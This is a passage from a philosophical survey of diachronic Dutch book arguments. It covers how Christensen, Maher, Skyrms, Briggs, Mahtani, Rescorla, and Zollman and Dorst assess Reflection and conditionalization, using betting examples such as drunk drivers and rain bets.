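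Both conditions are necessary on this view. A politician has no reason to match the credences of an opponent who wants his party to do badly. Easwaran and Stern also describe two mathematicians in 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad, each confident of a different half of the solution to a famous problem. They want the same thing, but the Cold War prevents them from communicating, so it is unfortunate but not irrational that they don't put the halves together.

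Easwaran and Stern think that people usually ought to conditionalize, because most can coordinate with their later selves through memory and intention, but they deny that this is a universal rule. One of their exceptions is a person who drank too much last night and can't remember what she learned. It may have been irrational to drink so much, but it is not obvious that anything is wrong with her credences this morning just because they don't fit last night's. Easwaran and Stern leave open whether it counts against her that she could have stayed sober. Coordination therefore tends to fail in the situations that give people reason to distrust their later judgement. You can't arrange to reason soberly at midnight if you know that you will be drunk then. So the objection that a future self is not a stranger is a good reply to Christensen in ordinary cases but a weak one where self-doubt is justified.

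Easwaran and Stern also extend Christensen's objection to arguments based on accuracy, which were not prominent when he wrote. According to some of these arguments, a person should keep the total inaccuracy of her credences at different times low. But we can also add up the inaccuracy of two people's credences. In one example, the rival palaeontologists Edward and Othniel disagree about which end of a fossil's spine the head belongs on, and each is 80% confident of his own answer. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, their total is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 whoever is right. If both were 50% confident, it would be 0.5. Moving to 50% would therefore be certain to lower their total, but as competitors they have no reason to want that. Anyone who argues this way for agreement over time has to explain why a person should care about the total across her own life.

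Huttegger's accuracy argument for Reflection also has a counterpart for couples, although it does not add up totals. If a husband's credence in rain is 0.25 on the supposition that his wife's is 0.5, then on that supposition he expects her credence to be less accurate than his. It doesn't follow that either of them has made a mistake.

Some philosophers go further than Christensen. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that when we evaluate rationality, the relation between one person at two times does not differ importantly from the relation between two people. He accepts that this conflicts with both conditionalization and Reflection. Philosophers who hold this view usually try to replace rules about how beliefs should change with rules about beliefs at a single moment that would have much the same results. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising replacements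 so far have failed, and sketches a new one.

### Doubting what one believes now

Christensen's 1991 objection applies only to bets made at different times. Sobel also defended a principle about the present, which says that your credence in A must be r on the supposition that your credence in A is *now* r. A bookmaker can make all the bets against someone who violates this principle at the same time, so Christensen needed a new reply in *Epistemic Self-Respect* (2007).

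He began with another version of the Messiah case. Suppose reputable psychologists tell you that most people brought up in your culture, including those who sincerely deny it, have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. You think it unlikely that you have such a credence, but you can't rule it out. On the supposition that you do, the probability you give to being the Messiah should be less than one in a million, since millions of other people would have the same credence, but the principle requires it to be one in ten thousand.

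The bookmaker can still profit from the agent, but Christensen argued that the bookmaker does so by knowing her actual credence, which she doesn't know. With an ordinary Dutch book, the agent loses money however the world turns out. Here, the bets the bookmaker places would have paid her in some situations where her credences were different. Christensen considered this a stronger objection to the strategy for Reflection than the one he had made in 1991. In the rain example, if tomorrow's credence is not 0.5, the agent has made only the first two bets and loses $2. Those bets would have won her $18 if her credence had been 0.5 and the day had stayed dry.

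Christensen thought there are limits to how much you may distrust your present beliefs. Suppose you are 90% sure that your credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8, and you think that if it is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. By the probability axioms, your credence in sun must then be between 0.54 and 0.64, so if it really is 0.8, you are incoherent. But the same would follow if you had these opinions about your wife's credence and your own happened to be 0.8 as well. Christensen concluded that we owe our own beliefs no special respect and need only take account of whatever we regard as evidence.

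Christensen's other 2007 paper, on Murphy's Law, deals with doubts about logic. Sobel's "ideal intellects" are certain that they are coherent. Suppose you have just proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells you that someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee that causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it, and that they don't notice. You happen to be immune, and your proof is correct. You should still become less confident in the theorem, although the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth.

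Christensen describes this as a conflict between three ideals: an agent's beliefs should respect logic, they should be proportioned to her evidence, and her confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable she thinks her reasoning was. He doubts that an agent with limited information can satisfy all three, even if she never makes a mistake. He still keeps all three as ideals, much as scientists value both simplicity and fit with the data when the two conflict.

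This creates a problem for conditionalization that doesn't depend on betting. An agent who starts with credence 1 in the theorem and conditionalizes will still have credence 1 after any evidence, including the news about the coffee.

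## Whether the loss is certain: foresight, refusal and tests for incoherence

Christensen granted that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who violates Reflection. Maher disagreed, because an agent who distrusts her later self knows what that self will do when the bookmaker comes back, so she can refuse to deal with him at the start. Maher credited this point to Isaac Levi, who made it in 1987. Maher found Christensen's objection persuasive but thought it unnecessary, since violators of Reflection were not exposed to the loss.

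### Seeing the second bet coming

In Maher's example, you are certain that you can't drive safely after ten drinks. You also know that after ten drinks you would be certain that you could. You think there is an even chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. A bookmaker offers you one bet today and will offer another tonight if you are drunk. The payoffs are in units of utility, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for you:

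| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You stay sober | −1 | Not offered | −1 |
| You get drunk and can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| You get drunk and can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Taken alone, the first bet looks good. You expect to win 2 if you drink and to lose 1 if you don't, so its expected utility is 1/2. The second bet will look good tonight, because you will be sure of winning it. But you can work all of this out today. Taking the first bet will leave you 1 unit down whatever happens, and refusing it will leave you level, so you refuse it.

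Refusing a bet that seems favourable by your own credences may look like cheating, since the argument treats credences as dispositions to bet. Maher compares this to refusing a bet because of tax. Suppose your credence in rain is 1/2 and someone offers you an even-money bet on it, but you will owe tax on winnings and can't deduct losses. You would turn the bet down without changing your mind about the weather. The second bet, like the tax, changes what the first bet is worth to you.

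Maher considers two ways to repair the argument. The first supposes that you aren't sure the bookmaker will come back. If you think the chance of a second offer is below one in three, the first bet is worth taking, and the bookmaker can then make you lose by returning. But you have only risked a loss in the hope of a gain, which is not irrational. Maher compares this to going for a walk, which isn't irrational even though his neighbour could shoot him whenever he walks past the house.

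The other repair is to claim that a rational person never expects to make choices she now thinks are bad. Maher replies that she might expect someone to drug her, and that the claim just restates Reflection, which would make the argument circular. Trusting one's drugged choices also has odd results. Imagine a harmless pill that will make you certain how a coin will land, though you can't tell in advance whether it will convince you of heads or tails. A bookmaker will pay you $1 if you guess the toss correctly and charge you $2 if you don't. If you satisfied Reflection, you would expect to win after taking the pill, so you ought to take it, even though you would only be betting on a guess at bad odds.

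### A bookmaker who does not go home

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that Lewis's theorem contains no mistake, because in its original setting the agent posts her prices and has to honour them. He also showed that letting her refuse bets makes less difference than Maher thought. Maher had assumed that if she turns down the first bet, the bookmaker offers her no more.

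Suppose that in the race example the bookmaker will offer $40 for a $100 ticket on the rival if the favourite withdraws, whether or not the agent bet with him on Monday. She knows that she will sell. By her Monday credences the ticket will then be worth $60, so she expects to lose $20 on the sale, which has a 0.5 chance of happening. Refusing Monday's bets therefore has an expected cost of $10, the same amount she is sure to lose by accepting them. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to every bet to make it attractive, she does better by accepting Monday's bets, even though she foresees the sure loss, because she then collects the extra money more often.

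The bookmaker isn't bluffing, either. If he shares her Monday credences and updates by conditionalization, he will gladly pay $40 for a ticket he values at $60.

Skyrms was defending conditionalization, but the same reasoning applies to Maher's drinker. If the second bet will be on offer tonight whatever she does today, refusing the first leaves her with an even chance of taking a bet on which she now expects to lose 3. Her expected loss is then 1.5, worse than the certain loss of 1.

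So Skyrms restores the loss, as long as the bookmaker is sure to return and the agent can't stop herself from betting with him. It is harder to say that the loss reveals a fault in her present credences, because she is choosing the cheapest option she has. If a friend agreed to keep her away from bookmakers tonight, she could take the first bet today and expect to gain half a unit. Her money is at risk because she will bet while drunk, which she already knows is a bad idea.

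Skyrms would not tell her to change her credences to avoid the loss. He agreed with Maher that rationality does not require coherence no matter what one must give up for it. If Ulysses adopted his later beliefs in advance, he would have to abandon his original opinion, and he would not be conditionalizing then either.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, questions whether we can assess the series of bets at all. On his view, a person's options at any time are only the decisions she can make at that time. The drinker decides about one bet today and perhaps another tonight, but the whole losing series is never a single option for her, so the fact that the series is bad does not show that she is irrational. This is a good defence of someone who merely expects to bet badly later. It is a weaker defence of someone who adopts a bad updating rule on Monday, since adopting a rule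 is itself a decision.

### Briggs's test

Briggs finds Skyrms's reply compelling, and also disagrees with Christensen about beliefs at different times, arguing that nobody could reason or make plans without some coherence between them. But Briggs does not think every guaranteed loss reveals incoherence. Some sets of bets lose money in every possible world, while others lose only in worlds where the agent has the credences that led her to make them. Briggs calls both kinds Dutch books, but holds that only the first kind reveals incoherence.

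The idea comes from G. E. Moore, who observed that we can suppose that something we believe is false. If a person believes both P and not-P, her beliefs can't all be true. A person who believes *that she believes* both has self-doubt in Briggs's sense. She may be wrong about herself, but what she believes is possible.

To apply the test, we work out what the agent's actual bets would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where she would not have made them. The agent who had credence 0.51 both that a horse would win and that it would not is incoherent, because her two tickets together lose two cents in every world, whatever she believes there.

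The rain bets give a different result. The first two bets lose the agent $2 if her credence tomorrow is not 0.5, but they would win her $18 in a world where it is 0.5 and the day stays dry. If her credence is 0.5, she makes all three bets and again loses $2. But the same three bets would leave her $18 ahead in a world where her credence is not 0.5 and it rains, because she would lose $2 on the first, the second would be void and the third would pay $20. By Briggs's test, the bets reveal self-doubt and not incoherence.

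Briggs applies the test to Reflection only in the case where the agent does not make the third bet. This matters because, when she does make it, the bets can lose in every world. Suppose there is an even chance that the drug LSQ will give you a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, and the bookmaker uses $100 tickets. If the drug works, you will make all three bets. In a world where it doesn't work, those bets would lose you $49.50 on the side bet and win you at most $1 on the ticket you bought for $99, so they lose in every world. This is not a problem for Briggs, since someone whose credence jumps to 0.99 because of a drug has actually failed to conditionalize, and not only suspected that she would.

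To apply the test to conditionalization, Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence. If the favourite withdraws, the agent in the race example makes all four bets and loses $10. In a world where the favourite ran and the rival lost, the same bets would leave her $30 ahead, because she would have paid $70, collected $60 on Bet 2 and kept the $40 from Bet 4. The assumption excludes this world, since only worlds where what she learned is true count. She loses $10 in all of those, whether she learned that the favourite withdrew or that it ran. So planning to depart from conditionalization is incoherent, while violating Reflection need not be.

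### What if she knows her own credence?

In *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), Anna Mahtani objected to the test. If we ignore worlds that conflict with what the agent has learned, we must also ignore worlds that conflict with what she has learned about herself. Suppose the agent in the rain example will know tomorrow whether her credence is 0.5. If it isn't, the world in which it is 0.5 and the day stays dry no longer counts, and she loses $2 in every world that remains. She is now incoherent according to the test, although we have only added some self-knowledge. Mahtani makes the same change to Talbott's spaghetti case. The diner suspects that she will forget what she ate, and a later offer of a bet on it will show her how confident she is. It is hard to see how learning this could make her incoherent.

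Briggs accepted the result in correspondence, on the ground that a coherent agent must be certain that she will conditionalize, and that merely happening to do so is not enough. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone watching a chess game might hear from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves, quickly work out the right answer, and still not be quite certain that she reasoned correctly. We would not normally call her incoherent. Mahtani's objection seems right, and it affects the people Briggs's distinction was supposed to protect, since many self-doubters know how confident they feel.

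Mahtani (2015) proposes a different test, modelled on logical consistency, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. An agent is incoherent if some set of bets that she accepts would lose her money whatever the non-logical words in them meant. The two tickets on the horse show incoherence by this test, because exactly one of them pays out whatever "the horse will win" means. The rain bets don't show it, because she can make money on them if their words are reinterpreted. Suppose that tomorrow her credence in rain is 0.5, but we reinterpret "credence" to mean half of her actual credence. The sentence "her credence in rain is 0.5" is then false, so she loses the first bet and the second is void. The bookmaker still offers the third, because he can see the figure 0.5 beside "rain" in his list of her credences. If "rain" keeps its meaning and it rains, she finishes $18 ahead.

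Mahtani leaves open whether her test supports conditionalization. It does if the bookmaker may know in advance how the agent will respond to each piece of evidence, even if the agent will have forgotten other evidence by then. Mahtani suggests that we might instead allow the bookmaker to know only how the agent would respond if she forgot nothing. The test would then support a weaker rule that allows for forgetting.

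She also acknowledges the awkward result that the test classes anyone who doubts "There are at least two things" as incoherent. The sentence can be written entirely in logical vocabulary, so reinterpretation can't make it false. Michael Rescorla raises a more basic objection in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (*Noûs*, 2023). People bet on what a sentence says, so changing its meaning changes the bet, and the fact that the agent would have won a different bet doesn't show that she could have won the original.

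### A bookmaker who can make mistakes

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani that the argument for Reflection fails, but he thinks it fails because the agent's loss is certain only if the bookmaker can't be wrong about her credence. The bookmaker must offer the third rain bet if her credence is 0.5 and withhold it otherwise. If he wrongly thinks it isn't 0.5, he won't offer the bet, and on a dry day she will keep the $18 she won on the first two bets.

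One could reply that the agent surely knows her own credence, and that the bookmaker may fairly know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know it. Few people could tell a credence of 0.5 from one very slightly lower, and people also make larger errors. For example, a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty may persuade himself that he thinks the client is innocent.

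Sobel's 1987 paper poses a problem for this answer because it is one of several works alleging that people who are wrong about their own credences are themselves open to a Dutch book. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, gives a reply similar to Christensen's, that the bookmaker wins only because he knows what the agent's credence is and she doesn't. He could win a bet on a coin toss in the same way if he had seen the coin land and she had not.

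Lewis's argument for conditionalization also assumes that the agent and the bookmaker both learn the truth about the race. Rescorla shows how to drop this assumption. Suppose that on Tuesday both become certain of the same thing, which may be false. Whatever they now believe, the bookmaker offers to buy the agent's ticket on the rival for $40, with the sale cancelled if the favourite in fact ran. If she is certain that the favourite withdrew, $40 is a fair price. If she is certain that it ran, she expects the sale to be void and has no reason to refuse. Either way, she loses $10 overall.

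No similar change repairs the argument for Reflection. Rescorla extends Skyrms's theorem to show that in cases of this kind, an agent who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss, even if she violates Reflection. The theorem covers Christensen's example of a woman who wrongly suspects her coffee contains LSQ, since she never stops conditionalizing. It doesn't cover people who lose their memories, or people who really are drugged and stop conditionalizing as a result.

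The argument might still work against Mahtani's diner, who will in fact know her own credence. Rescorla replies that a loss must be certain from the agent's own point of view. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so anyone who bets that they are different planets is bound to lose, but someone who doesn't know they are the same planet could not foresee the loss. Similarly, the diner may think she might misjudge her own confidence, but Rescorla's reply depends on her having that doubt.

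### Finding out what one believes by betting

Zollman and Dorst ask how long an agent's ignorance of her own credences can last. They imagine someone with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it does, she will become certain of it, but if it lands tails she will stay at 0.5. The average of her possible later credences is 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

If the coin lands tails, she could work that out by noticing that her credence is still 0.5. She might fail to do so because she doesn't know her credence, in which case she thinks there is an even chance that the coin landed heads and she is already certain of it. Or she may know her credence but have become unstable, so that she now takes seriously a possibility she had previously ruled out, that the coin landed heads and left her unsure.

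Suppose she must post her prices each day, and the bookmaker can buy or sell at those prices. Today he buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If her price tomorrow is still 50 cents, he sells her two such tickets. She loses 50 cents however the coin lands. Unlike the unstable agent, the agent who doesn't know her own credence can avoid this loss, because when she sees that she is about to post a price of 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails. But her credence in heads then drops to zero, and she no longer violates Reflection.

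The same happens if the bookmaker makes the offers and watches how she responds. He buys ten tickets on heads for $5 today, and tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she refuses, he knows the coin landed tails, and he offers her twenty tickets for $10. She can avoid the loss by learning from her own refusal, but then she again satisfies Reflection.

In a third version, the bookmaker must decide today what he will offer on both days and can't react to anything she does. The unstable agent still loses. The agent who doesn't know her own credence is safe, and she has good reason to trust her later self, who will either keep her current credence or be certain of the truth. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads and staying at 0.5 in every case, but that would only throw away information.

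All of this assumes that the agent is known to act reliably on her credences. If so, she can find out what they are by acting, and violations of Reflection that come from not knowing them won't last long. They can last if the link between belief and action is noisy, because someone who accepts an even-money bet might be only 40% confident and have accepted it through a random fluctuation. But noise also undermines the ordinary Dutch book. A person with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails might randomly refuse one of the two bets, so her loss is no longer certain either. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging people by their underlying credences, but leave open what the bookmaker should then be allowed to know.

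Their results are less helpful to people who expect to be drunk or drugged, because those people may know exactly how confident they will feel. According to Zollman and Dorst, anyone who violates Reflection while certain that she will know her later credences can lose even to a bookmaker who fixes all his offers in advance. They regard the unstable agent as incoherent and arguably irrational. That judgement seems fair if she is free to correct the way she updates, but harsh if she expects another person to drug her.
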